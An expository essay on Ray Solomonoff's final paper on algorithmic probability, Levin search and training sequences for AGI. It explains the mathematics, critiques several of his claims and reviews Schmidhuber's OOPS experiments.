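# Ray Solomonoff's "Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI" (2010)

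## The paper's origins and the theory of probability behind it

Ray Solomonoff (1926–2009) was an American researcher and a founder of algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in a piece of data by the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. In his last paper, *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI* (2010), he set out a plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to solve problems of almost any kind. The machine receives problems one at a time and searches for a program that solves each. It tries programs in an order that depends on the probabilities it assigns to them. After every success it revises those probabilities, so that whatever helped with one problem is easier to find for the next. Solomonoff thought this method, with a well-chosen series of problems, was enough for a true AGI.

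Solomonoff finished the paper in late November 2009, as his widow Grace Solomonoff (2026) recounts in *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability*, and died on 7 December, aged 83. On 7 March 2010, Marcus Hutter of the Australian National University read it aloud in the session on universal search at AGI-10 (2010), the Third Conference on Artificial General Intelligence, in Lugano, Switzerland.

### Fifty years of earlier work

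Much of the paper's plan dates back to *An Inductive Inference Machine* (1956), a manuscript Solomonoff circulated that summer at the Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name. It described a machine that learns arithmetic from correctly worked examples. Each example is a seven-by-ten grid of symbols, and a problem is a grid with a few squares left blank. The machine fills the blanks using small patterns of symbols that have predicted well before, and it makes new patterns to try by joining old successful ones. Solomonoff worked through twenty sample problems on paper. He was already writing about training sequences (ordered series of problems meant to teach the machine), the size of the "logical jumps" a learner must make between lessons, and machines that could work on improving themselves.

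The 1956 machine had no principled way to decide which new pattern to try first. Solomonoff gave each pattern a "utility" score from formulas he had more or less improvised, and in a 1980 marginal note he traced some serious difficulties with the model to those scores. He replaced them with algorithmic probability (ALP), which he published in a 1960 report and more fully in a two-part 1964 article. In 1978 he proved a theorem about how well ALP predicts.

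According to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926–2009* (Gács and Vitányi, 2011), the mathematician Leonid Levin arrived in Boston that same year and became Solomonoff's friend. Levin had devised a search method that divides computing time among candidate solutions. Solomonoff combined it with his own theory in *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence* (1986), which describes a general problem solver that compresses each solution into its existing knowledge before moving on to the next problem. He acknowledged that "very little has been programmed." The only program he had written specifically for the system compressed text by defining new symbols for short sequences in it.

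A 1989 paper made the training sequence the main subject of research. A report for a 2002 workshop followed, and the 2010 paper updates its 2003 revision. The report's abstract, in *Abstracts of Selected Publications of Ray Solomonoff*, describes a "Scientist's Assistant" that starts with a small set of problem-solving techniques and a probability distribution for choosing among them. From the start, it was to handle two kinds of problem: finding an input that gives a required output, as in solving an equation, and finding the best answer available within a time limit. It could also treat revising its own probabilities as a problem to solve.

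The 2010 version keeps Levin's search and the cycle of solving, updating and moving on to something harder, but its starting point is more modest. The machine begins with pairs of inputs and outputs and looks for functions that connect them. It assigns probabilities to the symbols from which it builds those functions, and it uses a fast, ready-made compression method for the first updating. Solomonoff left time-limited optimization, and with it the machine's work on its own updating, to a later "Phase 2".

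### How algorithmic probability works

Solomonoff held that every problem of induction can be expressed as predicting how a string of 0s and 1s continues. The difficulty is finding a rule that assigns a probability to every finite string. Given such a rule, Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a continuation as the probability of the longer string divided by the probability of the string seen so far.

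Solomonoff defines algorithmic probability (ALP) using a universal computer, one that can imitate any other computer. The machine reads bits from an input tape and writes on an output tape, both of which move only forward, and does its working on a third tape that moves both ways. A coin toss determines each input bit. The machine may print nothing, print a finite string and stop, print forever, or fall into an endless loop without printing. The ALP of a string x is the probability that the output begins with x.

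To calculate it, Solomonoff called any input that produces an output beginning with x a "code for x". Many codes carry surplus bits at the end. A minimal code has none: remove its last bit and it is no longer a code for x. A particular run of n coin tosses has probability 2^−n, so a minimal code contributes 2 to the power of minus its length, and the ALP of x is the sum over all of them:

P_M(x) = Σ 2^−|S_i(x)|

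Here M is the reference machine, the universal computer in use, and |S_i(x)| is the length in bits of the i-th minimal code for x. Counting only minimal codes prevents double counting, because no minimal code is the beginning of another, so a single sequence of coin flips cannot start with two of them. If x had just two minimal codes, of 3 and 5 bits, its probability would be 1/8 + 1/32, or about 0.16.

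The probability that the next bit is a 1 is then

P_M(x1) / (P_M(x0) + P_M(x1))

The denominator is the sum of the two continuations' probabilities rather than P_M(x), because P_M(x) also includes the probability of inputs that make the machine print x and then nothing more. In Levin's version of the theory, the two probabilities can therefore sum to less than P_M(x). Solomonoff preferred to normalize them, and he argued with Levin about this for years.

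Strings with short codes get high probabilities, which is a form of Ockham's razor. A million 1s in a row has a very short program, while a million bits without any pattern need a program about as long as themselves. The choice of M changes the probabilities by at most a constant factor, because one universal machine can run another's codes once it has a fixed set of translation instructions. If the translation takes 50 bits, the first machine gives every string at least 2^−50 times the probability that the second gives it. This factor is tiny, but it stays the same however long the string grows.

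### Completeness

Solomonoff based his case for ALP on four properties. The most important is completeness, the ability to find any describable regularity in data from a fairly small sample. The 1978 theorem makes this precise for bits generated by a computable process μ, which may be random. At each step, μ and ALP each give a probability that the next bit is 1. If M needs k bits to describe μ, the expected sum of the squared differences between these probabilities is at most ½ k ln 2, or about 0.35k, for a sequence of any length.

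For a source that takes 100 bits to describe, the expected total squared error over the whole future of the sequence is at most about 35. Each error of 0.5 or more adds at least 0.25 to that total, so one should expect fewer than 140 such errors.

The proof relies on ALP being a mixture that includes every computable source. The probability that random input begins with the k bits describing μ is 2^−k, so P_M(x) is never less than about 2^−k times the probability μ gives x. The natural logarithm of ALP's probability for the observed data is therefore at most k ln 2 below the logarithm of μ's probability. At each step, the expected difference between the logarithms is at least twice the squared error, which gives the factor of ½ in the error bound.

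Gács and Vitányi illustrate the theorem with a sequence whose even-numbered bits are the binary digits of π and whose odd-numbered bits are coin tosses. ALP's probabilities approach certainty for the even-numbered bits and one half for the odd-numbered ones, with no advance information that the sequence has two parts.

Solomonoff was wrong to conclude in the 2010 paper that the squared error must shrink faster than 1/n because the sum of 1/n over all n is infinite. A finite total forces the errors toward zero but allows rare larger ones. Suppose the squared error is 1/j² at each step 2^j (steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on) and zero at all other steps. The total is finite (about 1.64), yet the squared error at step 1,024 is 1/100, about ten times 1/n, and the ratio keeps growing at later powers of two. The 1/n claim holds if the expected errors decline smoothly, a condition that Gács and Vitányi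 include when they state it.

The comparison with ordinary statistics also makes ALP look somewhat better than it is. In 1986 Solomonoff noted that the total error of conventional methods grows in proportion to the logarithm of n, while ALP's stays below a constant. He explained that the difference arises because statistical models usually have parameters with infinitely many digits, while the theorem assumes a source with a finite description.

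### Incomputability

No program can calculate P_M(x) exactly. It would have to find every code for x, but because of Turing's halting problem, it cannot always tell whether an input that is still running will ever print x. A program can estimate P_M(x) by adding up the contributions of the codes it finds, and this estimate rises toward the true value as the program runs more inputs for longer.

Solomonoff argued that any complete method must be incomputable. His Appendix B proves this by constructing, for any computable predictor, a sequence of bits that it predicts badly. If the predictor gives a probability below one half that the first bit is a 1, that bit is set to 1; otherwise it is set to 0. Each later bit is set by the same rule, after the predictor has seen the bits before it. The predictor is wrong by at least 0.5 at every step, so its total squared error after n steps is at least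 n/4 and grows without limit.

We can apply this construction to Laplace's rule, in which the probability of a symbol is proportional to the number of times it has occurred plus one. The rule initially gives a 1 probability one half, so the first bit is 0. The probability of a 1 then falls to 1/3, so the second bit is 1. It returns to one half, so the third bit is 0. Continuing this way produces 010101..., a simple alternating pattern that Laplace's rule fails to predict however long it runs.

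ALP would learn that sequence quickly, and it would eventually learn any other sequence built this way. A program can generate such a sequence by running the predictor and doing the opposite. That program is only slightly longer than the predictor, so the sequence has a finite description and the theorem applies. This method does not work against ALP, because each step requires the predictor's exact probability and no program can compute ALP's. A sequence that does the opposite of ALP at every step exists mathematically, but no program generates it, so the theorem does not cover it.

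So far Solomonoff was right. He went further and claimed that incomputability does no harm in practice, calling this "a true 'Win, Win'". He argued by analogy with the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest route through many cities. When there are too many cities for an exact solution, people try routes and keep the best. They never learn how far it is from the optimum, but they can always tell which of two routes is shorter, and nobody rejects a good route because it hasn't been proved the shortest. With ALP, he argued, we can likewise always tell which of two approximations is better, and by how much.

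The analogy holds for the probability of the data already seen but fails for the prediction, which is what a user wants. A prediction is a ratio of two estimates, and the ratio can rise or fall even though each estimate only rises. Suppose a search has found one 20-bit code for x0 and one 20-bit code for x1, so the prediction is even odds. If the search then finds a 12-bit code for x0, the probability of a 1 drops below half a percent. Further searching might reverse that, and no calculation can rule it out. In *Solomonoff Induction*, the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg (2026) gives a proof that the predictions are computable only in the limit, with no assurance that a later approximation is more accurate than an earlier one.

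Any approximation of ALP that Solomonoff built would also lack completeness, the property for which he had chosen ALP. To make a prediction, the machine must stop searching at some point, and a fixed rule for stopping makes it a computable predictor. The result in Appendix B about computable predictors then applies to it.

This limitation does not really defeat the practical case, because every rival method that runs on a computer shares it, and Solomonoff could fairly say that his at least made it visible. To estimate future error he recommended cross-validation, which tests a predictor on data held back from it and works as well for an approximation of ALP as for any other method. But this shows only that ALP is no worse off than its rivals, which is a much weaker claim than "win, win". Even Hutter, Legg and Vitányi, who are sympathetic to the theory, call incomputability its main drawback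 in their encyclopedia article *Algorithmic probability* (2007).

### Subjectivity

The third property is that ALP depends on the choice of reference machine, M. Solomonoff treated this choice as a way to include prior knowledge, though critics usually see the dependence as a weakness in a theory of universal prediction. A machine whose basic instructions suit the subject gives short codes to the functions that matter there, which lowers the error bound. If a better-chosen M cuts the description of a source from 1,000 bits to 100, the bound falls from about 347 to 35. ALP remains complete as long as M is still universal.

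He also brought learning into the theory this way. Suppose the machine faces 100 induction problems. Ideally it would find one short code for all of them, but that search could take very long. A faster way is to solve the first problem with M and then alter M into a new machine, M′, whose predictions on the second problem match those M would have made if it had considered both problems together. M′ then holds everything learned from the first problem. The same step produces M″ after the second problem, and so on to the hundredth. An exact M′ exists but takes far too long to construct, so in practice the machine has to approximate it. The 2010 design does this with the guiding probability distribution, which is the set of probabilities the machine assigns to candidate programs.

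Solomonoff's emphasis changed. In 1986 he stressed that the choice of M makes little difference when there is plenty of data. By 2003 he thought that good predictions usually require a different universal distribution for each field of problems, as the abstract of another report in his collection shows.

### Diversity

Algorithmic probability (ALP) sums over all the codes for a string. This is equivalent to averaging over every possible predictor, with each weighted by its prior probability times the probability it assigned to the data so far. Minimum Description Length and Minimum Message Length, two well-known statistical methods, use only the best model.

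An example from Solomonoff's 1986 paper shows how much this changes. An intelligence test presents three pairs of figures, and in each pair the right-hand figure is the left-hand one turned upside down. Which of two further pairs belongs with them: one that also shows a figure and its inversion, or one that shows the same figure twice? The first candidate gives a set that a single operation describes, while the second needs an extra operation and therefore a longer description. Solomonoff supposed, for illustration, that the set with the first candidate has codes of 100, 103, 103 and 105 bits, and the set with the second has codes of 105, 107 and 108 bits. The sums are:

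- first candidate: 2^−100 × (1 + 1/8 + 1/8 + 1/32) = 1.281 × 2^−100
- second candidate: 2^−100 × (1/32 + 1/128 + 1/256) = 0.043 × 2^−100

The odds are 29.8 to 1 in favour of the first. The shortest codes alone, 100 bits against 105, give odds of 2^5, or 32 to 1. Counting the longer codes as well therefore lowers the first's probability only from 97.0 to 96.8 percent.

The gap can be much larger. If the second set had forty different codes of 105 bits each, its sum would be 1.25 × 2^−100, nearly level with the first, but a method that used only the shortest code would still give odds of 32 to 1. Solomonoff accepted that for a single kind of prediction, discarding the other models usually does little harm. His main argument for keeping them concerned sequences of problems. The model that worked best yesterday may fail tomorrow, and scientists often build the next theory out of parts of older,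 discarded ones, so a machine that has kept many second-rate models has more parts to build with. This is plausible, but its support comes from the history of science, with a brief reference to the Irish potato famine, and not from the convergence theorem.

### Is universal induction really universal?

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam used the same kind of argument as Appendix B against Rudolf Carnap, who had taught Solomonoff at Chicago and hoped for a formal logic of induction. In Sterkenburg's reconstruction, Putnam asked that a universal method eventually detect every computable pattern and also be computable itself, but no method can meet both requirements.

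Sterkenburg reads Levin's version of the theory of ALP as an attempt to escape the contradiction. Levin widened the class of predictors to include those whose underlying probabilities a program can approach from below. This wider class has a universal member, ALP, so the contradiction disappears at that level. But it returns for the predictions, which no program can approach even from below. Sterkenburg concludes that ALP does not come close to meeting Putnam's demands, and that it instead shows that nothing can meet them.

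He adds that if one gives up on computability, a weighted average of all computable probability distributions is simpler and works just as well. Solomonoff had described that method himself in 1964. Because it also converges on every computable source, Solomonoff's 2010 statement that ALP was the "only complete induction method" he knew of is true only if "ALP" refers to the whole family of methods.

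Sterkenburg also doubts that simplicity has much to do with ALP's success. The convergence proof requires every computable source to have some positive weight, but it doesn't require simpler sources to have more. The weights do affect how much error accumulates before the predictions become accurate, and less accumulates when the source has a short description. But "short" means short on M, and a different universal machine can reverse the order. For a given string, the ratio between the probabilities that two machines assign can be arbitrarily large, so the constant factor from the translation argument matters here. After any finite amount of data, some universal machine assigns the higher probability to the continuation that everyone would call absurd.

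His last objection applies most directly to a plan to build something. Solomonoff advised approximating ALP as closely as possible. But for any computable predictor, one can design a universal machine on which that predictor counts as an approximation of ALP, so the advice rules out no computable predictor until someone argues for a particular M. That means arguing for particular assumptions about the world, which a universal method was supposed to avoid. The long-run agreement between different machines doesn't answer the objection, because two computable approximations need not agree even in the long run.

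Solomonoff had little patience with this style of criticism. In a 1997 paper on whether ALP solves the problem of induction, he wrote that the only argument worth considering was whether the methods give good probabilities for future events. For practical use he proposed approximations with limited computing resources, and he granted that some of their properties differ from those of ALP. Gács and Vitányi defend the formula in a more measured way, accepting as justified the criticism that it is incomputable while the sources it predicts are computable. But no method predicts every sequence, and results in this field typically show that a successful predictor must lie outside the class of sources it predicts. They consider the mismatch normal and see the formula as an ideal that embodies some principles for practical prediction.

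Sterkenburg has the stronger argument on the philosophical question. Nobody can run the universal method, and every runnable version depends on a choice that the theory leaves open, so the method has not solved the problem of induction. These objections matter less to the 2010 plan, because Solomonoff no longer wanted a neutral M. He wanted one loaded with knowledge, and he expected to keep changing it. But this also means that the completeness theorem is not enough to show that the machine would work. That depends on which assumptions go into M at the start and how well each solved problem improves them.

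## How the machine searches, learns and is taught

A problem for the machine is an input paired with the output it should give, such as the string "35, 41, +" and the number 76. Inputs and outputs may be strings, numbers or both. According to Solomonoff, this form covers tasks such as classification, curve fitting and grammar discovery. Once the machine has found a function that turns the input into the output, it can apply that function to new inputs.

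The machine writes candidate functions in a programming language such as Lisp or Forth, choosing each symbol from those the language's grammar allows at that point. Where the grammar allows k symbols, each initially has probability 1/k. A function's probability is the product of the probabilities of the choices made in writing it, so a function that takes five choices, each among four symbols, starts with probability 1/1,024. These probabilities are the guiding probability distribution (GPD).

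Levin search (Lsearch) runs the candidates on the input until one gives the right output. The machine adds the successful function to its list of past solutions, and a compression program looks for patterns in the list. A compressor saves space by giving shorter codes to more probable symbols, so it also supplies a probability for each symbol of the next function. Those probabilities become the new GPD for the next problem.

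### What the machine takes over from the programmer

The "heuristic programming" of the paper's title was the usual approach in early artificial intelligence. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that often shortens a search but may fail. The programmer works out how he would solve a kind of problem and writes a program that uses the same method. Solomonoff's example is finding a recursive function from some of its consecutive values. Given 1, 2, 6, 24, a programmer might notice that he divides each number by the one before, and write that step into the program.

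Solomonoff wanted the machine to discover the trick itself. Failing that, he wanted it to learn when to use the trick, or to break it into parts that help with other problems. He contrasted this with the General Problem Solver, a program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. In his 2003 lecture *The Universal Distribution and Machine Learning*, he complained that the program could solve a problem with great difficulty one day and take exactly as long to solve the same problem the next.

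A heuristic can be given to the machine as a set of probabilities. In his 1986 paper Solomonoff described a "planner" that examines a problem and assigns a probability to each of four approaches: splitting the problem into parts, restating it in an equivalent form, and using either of two specialized routines, such as an equation solver or a program for symbolic integration. The parts and restatements go back to the planner, so plans can grow to any length. Longer plans have lower probabilities, and the search usually reaches them later.

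### Levin search

The 1986 paper explains the order of the search by analogy with a gambling house. Every bet has the same prize, but the bets differ in cost and in the chance of winning, and nobody may make the same bet twice. To spend as little as possible before winning, a gambler should start with the bet that has the highest probability of winning per dollar. Suppose one bet costs $10 and wins half the time, and another costs $1 and wins a quarter of the time. A gambler who starts with the $1 bet, and makes the other only if the first loses, spends $8.50 on average. Starting with the $10 bet raises the average to $10.50. In the search for functions, running time takes the place of dollars, so the best order is by probability divided by time, highest first.

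Running times are unknown in advance, and some functions never stop. Lsearch therefore starts with a small time limit T and tests each function only while its running time is below T times its probability. If no function works, it doubles T and starts again. A function that never stops takes up only its allotted time in each round.

Suppose the solution has probability p and takes time t to test. The 2010 paper states that the search will take at most 2t/p, but this rule guarantees only 4t/p:

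1. The probabilities of all the functions add up to at most 1, so a round with limit T takes at most time T.
2. The search succeeds, at the latest, in the first round whose limit exceeds t/p. The limit before it, T/2, did not exceed t/p, so T is at most 2t/p.
3. The earlier rounds took at most T/2, T/4 and so on, which add up to less than T. The whole search therefore takes less than 2T, and so less than 4t/p.

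For example, a solution with probability 1/64 that needs 10 steps has a t/p of 640. If T starts at 1 and doubles each round, the solution gets only 8 steps in the round at T = 512, so the search succeeds in the next round, at T = 1,024. The limits of all eleven rounds add up to 2,047 steps, which is within 4t/p (2,560) but well over 2t/p (1,280).

Solomonoff had already done the same calculation correctly in his chapter *Algorithmic Probability: Theory and Applications* (2009), which gives 4t/p. The smaller figure appears as early as his working notes *LevinSearch79* (1979), which account for the repeated rounds but not for the last limit overshooting t/p. The error matters little, since a factor of two is tiny compared with the differences in p between problems. A machine that saved every unfinished program and resumed it in the next round would stay within 2t/p. Solomonoff also mentions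 a version that runs all the candidates in parallel and takes only t/p, but needs much more memory.

The size of 1/p matters far more. Levin's *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (1973) stated that for any problem whose solutions are quick to check, a single algorithm is as fast as the best possible one, apart from a constant factor and an added term that depends on the problem's length. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) gives the constant factor as 2 to the power of the length in bits of the best solver's description, so if that description is 50 bits long, the search could take about 10^15 times as long as running the solver itself.

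Solomonoff made the constant depend on what the machine knows. In 1986 he argued that if the probabilities contain everything known about solving a problem, and the only way to learn a candidate's running time is to try it, then Lsearch is within a factor of two of the fastest possible method. He warned that a superficial reader might think he was claiming to have solved most of artificial intelligence. The hard part is putting the knowledge into the probabilities, which the theorem assumes someone has already done.

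### Learning from a solution

Solomonoff's small algebra example from 1986 shows what the update has to achieve. The machine is given problems with their answers, such as "35, 41, +" with the answer 76 and "8, 9, ×" with the answer 72. It builds functions from seven symbols. R1, R2 and R3 stand for the three parts of the input, and Add, Sub, Mul and Div are operations. The function R1 R2 Add solves the first problem. If all seven symbols are equally likely, its probability is (1/7)³, or 1/343. That is already much higher than 1/65,536, the probability of spelling out the answer as a 16-bit number.

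Experience raises the 1/343, but how far depends on what the predictor takes into account. Laplace's rule looks only at how often each symbol has occurred. Prediction by Partial Matching (PPM) looks at the symbols just before the one it is predicting. After many examples, divided evenly among the four operations, the probabilities approach these values:

| What the predictor uses | Probability of R1 R2 Add | t/p |
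|---|---|---|
| Nothing (equal probabilities) | 1/343 | 343t |
| How often each symbol has occurred (Laplace's rule) | 1/108 | 108t |
| The preceding symbols of the function (PPM) | 1/4 | 4t |
| Those symbols and the sign in the problem | close to 1 | close to t |

Laplace's rule raises the probability of the solution R1, R2, Add no higher than 1/108, because R1 and R2 each make up a third of all the symbols and Add makes up a twelfth. PPM detects that every function starts with R1 followed by R2, which leaves only the choice among four operations. To make that choice, the predictor has to connect the plus sign in the problem with the symbol Add in the solution.

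The simplest version of the 2010 design can't make this last connection, because it compresses the list of past functions without the problems they solved, so the plus sign is not in the data. Solomonoff knew that the GPD should depend on the problem as well as on the part of the function already written, and he wanted that dependence to take any form a program can express. PPM was a fast way to start, and it finds some useful functions and some of the contexts in which to use them. But he thought it needed much modification, which was easy to specify in theory but hard to make fast. OOPS, the program Schmidhuber described in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, used Laplace's rule.

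Solomonoff had also looked at other predictors. Genetic programming, which breeds programs by mutation and recombination, can discover recursive functions but is very slow. Echo state machines, a type of neural network, are very fast but cannot handle recursion. Support vector regression predicts well but is slow and cannot handle recursion either.

### How much time compression saves

Solomonoff argues for PPM with a short calculation. Suppose a solution has probability 10^−16 and takes a microsecond to test. The search time, t/p, is then 10^10 seconds, or more than 300 years. A compressor that halves the length of the solution's code raises its probability to the square root, 10^−8. The search then takes about 100 seconds, 10^8 times faster. At a compression ratio of three, it would take about a fifth of a second.

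The arithmetic is right, but Solomonoff guessed the compression ratio. A recent version of PPM had compressed a 71-kilobyte file of Lisp code by a factor of 6.33. He recognized that much of this came from repeated long function names, and that compressing those does not help the search. From the results of weaker compressors, he guessed that the ratio without the names would be above two, and perhaps as high as three.

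Even that guess is probably too hopeful, for two reasons. First, the ratio compares the compressed file with ordinary text, which spends eight bits on every character. The GPD starts from a grammar that already rules out badly formed functions, so part of the compressor's gain comes from removing waste that the machine never had. Second, the ratio is an average over a whole file, while the search time depends on the one function that solves the new problem. If the problem is of a new kind, its solution will contain the parts that are hardest to predict from past solutions. Solomonoff did conclude from the compression results that the machine would not get the full benefit until its training sequence was long, because the best ratios came from long files.

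### Keeping several solutions, and merging machines

In the fuller version of the design, the machine looks for more than one solution to each problem. Ten problems with two solutions each give 2^10, or 1,024, possible sets of one solution per problem. The machine compresses each set, keeps perhaps the 30 with the shortest codes, and weights them by code length, as algorithmic probability (ALP) does. For a new input, it takes the weighted average of the 30 predictions. It also uses the 30 codes to set the probabilities for writing new functions.

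This lets the machine choose a solution by how well it fits with the others. A function that is slightly too long on its own may share parts with the solutions to nine other problems, which would shorten the code for the whole set. But the number of sets doubles with every problem. After 100 problems there would be about 10^30, far too many to compress one by one, so the machine would have to discard most of them along the way. In the 2009 chapter, Solomonoff suggested something similar for the related task of discovering grammars, where a program could keep the best 10 or 100 grammars at each stage.

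He also proposed merging the GPDs of machines that had gone through different training sequences, and hoped that several research groups would use languages and update methods similar enough to allow it. The merged machine would average the probabilities, with weights that vary by context, as the better versions of PPM do with their internal predictors. Even a simple merger that gives equal weight to two machines' probabilities for whole functions produces one machine that covers both fields. Each function keeps at least half the higher of its two original probabilities, so the bound on the search time at most doubles.

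In the paper's introduction, Solomonoff promised more than this, a machine "more intelligent than any of the component machines". The obstacle, he wrote, is that simple merging does not create new functions by combining one machine's discoveries with another's. He quoted John von Neumann's remark that ten experts in one room are good, but ten experts in one head are far better. Averaging the machines' probabilities is closer to putting ten experts in one room.

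### Training sequences

Lsearch alone is practical only for very small problems, as Solomonoff acknowledged in 2002, because its running time grows exponentially with the size of the problem. With a training sequence, each new solution has a short description in terms of what the machine already knows. Suppose a solution takes 30 bits to describe from scratch. Finding it directly takes about 2^30, or a billion, times as long as testing it. If two easier problems come first and divide the work into three steps of 10 bits, the three searches together take only about 3,000 times as long as one test. In the 1979 notes, Solomonoff aimed for steps of about 10 bits, or perhaps up to 20.

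The saving depends on the update, because the function from each step must take few bits to use in the next. This gets harder as the collection of functions grows. With 1,000 equally likely functions, naming one takes about 10 bits, which uses up the whole step. So besides accumulating functions, the machine has to learn which ones suit which problems.

To plan the steps, a trainer uses the conceptual jump size (CJS). This is T/P, where T is the time needed to test a solution the trainer knows and P is the probability the machine gives that solution at that point. (T here is not the time limit in Lsearch.) According to an autobiographical passage that Grace Solomonoff quotes in *A Few Notes on Multiple Theories and Conceptual Jump Size*, Solomonoff had used T/P as a rough estimate of search time before he met Levin, but he had no proof that any search could achieve it. Solomonoff called the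 CJS an upper bound because the machine may find a better solution than the trainer's. With the doubling version of Lsearch, the guaranteed bound is four times the CJS.

If the CJS is a few minutes, the problem is feasible, but if it is centuries, the machine needs easier problems first. As training continues, P should rise for future problems, and Solomonoff proposed this rise as a rough measure of how fast the machine is learning. Eventually the machine will become too complicated for anyone to calculate P. The trainer then has to treat it like a human student, and infer which functions it has learned by seeing which problems it finds easy or hard.

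Solomonoff gave two ways to write a sequence of training problems. Working from the bottom up, the trainer starts with problems that the language's basic operations almost solve, then moves to problems whose solutions are simple combinations of functions already learned. Working from the top down, the trainer starts with a hard problem, splits its solution into simpler functions, invents problems that those functions solve, and keeps splitting until only basic operations are left. The machine then receives the problems in reverse order. For example, solving 3x + 5 = 20 requires subtracting 5 from 20 and dividing by 3, so exercises in subtraction and division would come before equations of this kind.

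A good training sequence enables the machine to solve many problems outside the sequence. Solomonoff advised choosing problems that a small number of powerful functions can solve. He had worked mainly on elementary algebra. The machine would learn to evaluate expressions and solve simple equations, then move on to harder equations, differentiation and integration. He also suggested using the definitions of operations in the mathematical software Maple and Mathematica, and G. S. Carr's *Synopsis of Elementary Results in Pure and Applied Mathematics*, the book from which the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had taught himself. After algebra, the machine would move on to English sentences about algebra, but not yet to word problems, which usually require knowledge of the outside world.

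Solomonoff warned most strongly against giving hard problems to a machine with too little training. He thought success achieved by adding computers would show progress in hardware more than in machine learning. The approach is tempting because Lsearch is easy to divide among many computers, but a thousand computers shorten a search by at most a factor of a thousand. That is about 10 bits, or a single step of the size he had in mind in 1979. The next problem of the same difficulty needs the thousand computers again unless the machine has learned something from the first.

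A training sequence is also limited to problems whose solutions the trainer knows. In Grace Solomonoff's notes, Alex Solomonoff answers the question of how such a machine could learn something that nobody knows. It could run short searches on all the available data and use the few regularities it happened to find as its training sequence. He expected this to be very slow, partly because there are countless ways to divide a large body of data into manageable problems.

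### Correcting failures, and Phase 2

If the machine fails to learn, Solomonoff would suspect that the jumps between problems are too large, or that the update fails to recognize useful functions and the conditions for using them. When the machine can't find a solution that the trainer knows, t/p can be lowered in two ways. A faster computer reduces t, and shorter codes for common sequences of operations increase p.

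Sometimes the trainer won't know how to break a jump into smaller ones, because people understand little of how they themselves learn. Solomonoff would first simplify the problem or add related problems as hints. If that failed, he was willing to do "a bit of 'Brain Surgery'" by programming the missing function directly into the language. This is heuristic programming again, because a person supplies the trick that the machine was supposed to discover. Doing this occasionally would do no harm, but a machine that needed it at every difficult step would have learned very little by itself.

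Solomonoff called everything described so far Phase 1. Phase 2 would add the time-limited problems. He thought these included most practical problems in science and engineering, as well as the problem of improving the GPD. To improve the GPD, the machine would look for the shortest code for all its past solutions that it could find in the time available. In 1986 he had suggested giving each update about as much time as the machine had spent on the problem itself. The machine would not need to detect that it was working on a part of itself, and that design gave it no means of doing so.

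A person would do the updating until the machine was ready for it. The 1979 notes call the problem solver TM1 and the system that improves its methods TM2, and Solomonoff wrote that he would be TM2 himself at first. He expected the machine to take over after enough training, but the algebra curriculum seems to be poor preparation. In *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* (2008), he pointed out that a system that makes small errors in algebra can be expected to make large ones when the questions suddenly turn to linguistics, because a source that covers both subjects takes much longer to describe. Compressing a list of programs is also a different subject from algebra, so Phase 2 would need a training sequence for it, which the 2010 paper does not supply.

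## What programs built on similar lines achieved

In 2002, Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss institute IDSIA, tested a system similar to the one Solomonoff describes. His OOPS (Optimal Ordered Problem Solver) runs a version of Levin search on one task after another and uses old solutions to speed up the search for new ones. It stores each successful program permanently, without compressing it, and later programs can call it or edit a copy of it.

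OOPS runs each program while still writing it. When the program needs another instruction, OOPS tries the possible ones in turn. If a program exceeds its share of the time limit, OOPS undoes its changes and tries another. For each new task, half the time goes to programs that begin with the most recent successful one. The other half goes to fresh programs, which must solve the new task and all the earlier ones.

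### Sixty tasks in four days

Schmidhuber gave OOPS a Forth-like language of 73 instructions and ran it on an ordinary PC. The first thirty tasks were to produce n 1s followed by n 2s, for each n up to 30. The other thirty were the Towers of Hanoi with up to 30 disks. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves.

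OOPS solved the first five number tasks with clumsy programs that did not work for larger n. On the sixth, after about 0.3 days, it found a five-instruction recursive program that works for every n, and it finished the other 24 tasks in about 20 milliseconds. The Hanoi tasks were harder, and the one with two disks took more than a day. About three days into the run, while working on three disks, OOPS found a ten-instruction program that solves the puzzle for any number of disks. The whole run took about four days. The 30-disk solution has more than a billion moves, whereas planning programs of the time usually failed beyond 15 disks because they searched for sequences of moves rather than for programs that generate them.

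OOPS solved 51 of the sixty tasks by running a program it already had, so it learned less than one would expect from the count. The important result is that the number tasks helped it with the Towers of Hanoi. In an earlier attempt without them, OOPS had not got past three disks in a week.

The first three instructions of the Hanoi program raise the probability of every instruction in the stored number program. This makes recursion instructions more likely in the next seven, which solve the puzzle. The whole program had a probability of 9.3 × 10^−11, while the last seven instructions alone would have had 4.5 × 10^−14. Schmidhuber estimated that the first three instructions made the search about 1,000 times faster and that it would have taken years without them.

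He had also given OOPS a good deal of help. He assigned the lowest numbers to the instructions for moving disks and swapping pegs, because programs can easily produce low numbers. He manually boosted the instructions that produce those numbers, as well as the instructions for doubling, subtracting one and boosting. He changed some of these settings between the number tasks and Hanoi.

The 1,000-fold speed-up depended on those settings. If all 73 instructions had started out equally likely, Schmidhuber's formula would give the seven-instruction solver a probability of 9 × 10^−14. The full ten-instruction program would have a probability of only about 2.5 × 10^−17, because the three instructions that use the earlier solution would also be improbable. Using the earlier solution would then have been slower than writing the Hanoi solver directly. Schmidhuber also noted that with a language containing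 only the seven instructions the solver uses, the system could have solved the ten-disk problem in under an hour without any training.

### Can learning slow the machine down?

OOPS was partly a response to a weakness in machines like Solomonoff's. In 1997 Schmidhuber and colleagues built a search that raised the probability of each successful program by a preset learning rate, an approach he compared to Solomonoff's proposals of 1986 and 1989. Probabilities must add up to 1, so raising some lowers others. If the next problem needs a function whose probability has dropped from one in a thousand to one in a million, the search takes a thousand times longer than if the machine had learned nothing. Schmidhuber objected that such changes were arbitrary and that the machine could not improve how it made them.

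OOPS avoids this by leaving the starting probabilities unchanged and reserving half the time for fresh programs. If a program with probability P solves the tasks in k steps, OOPS needs at most about 8k/P steps. Splitting the time, doubling the time limit, and undoing the effects of failed programs each contribute a factor of two.

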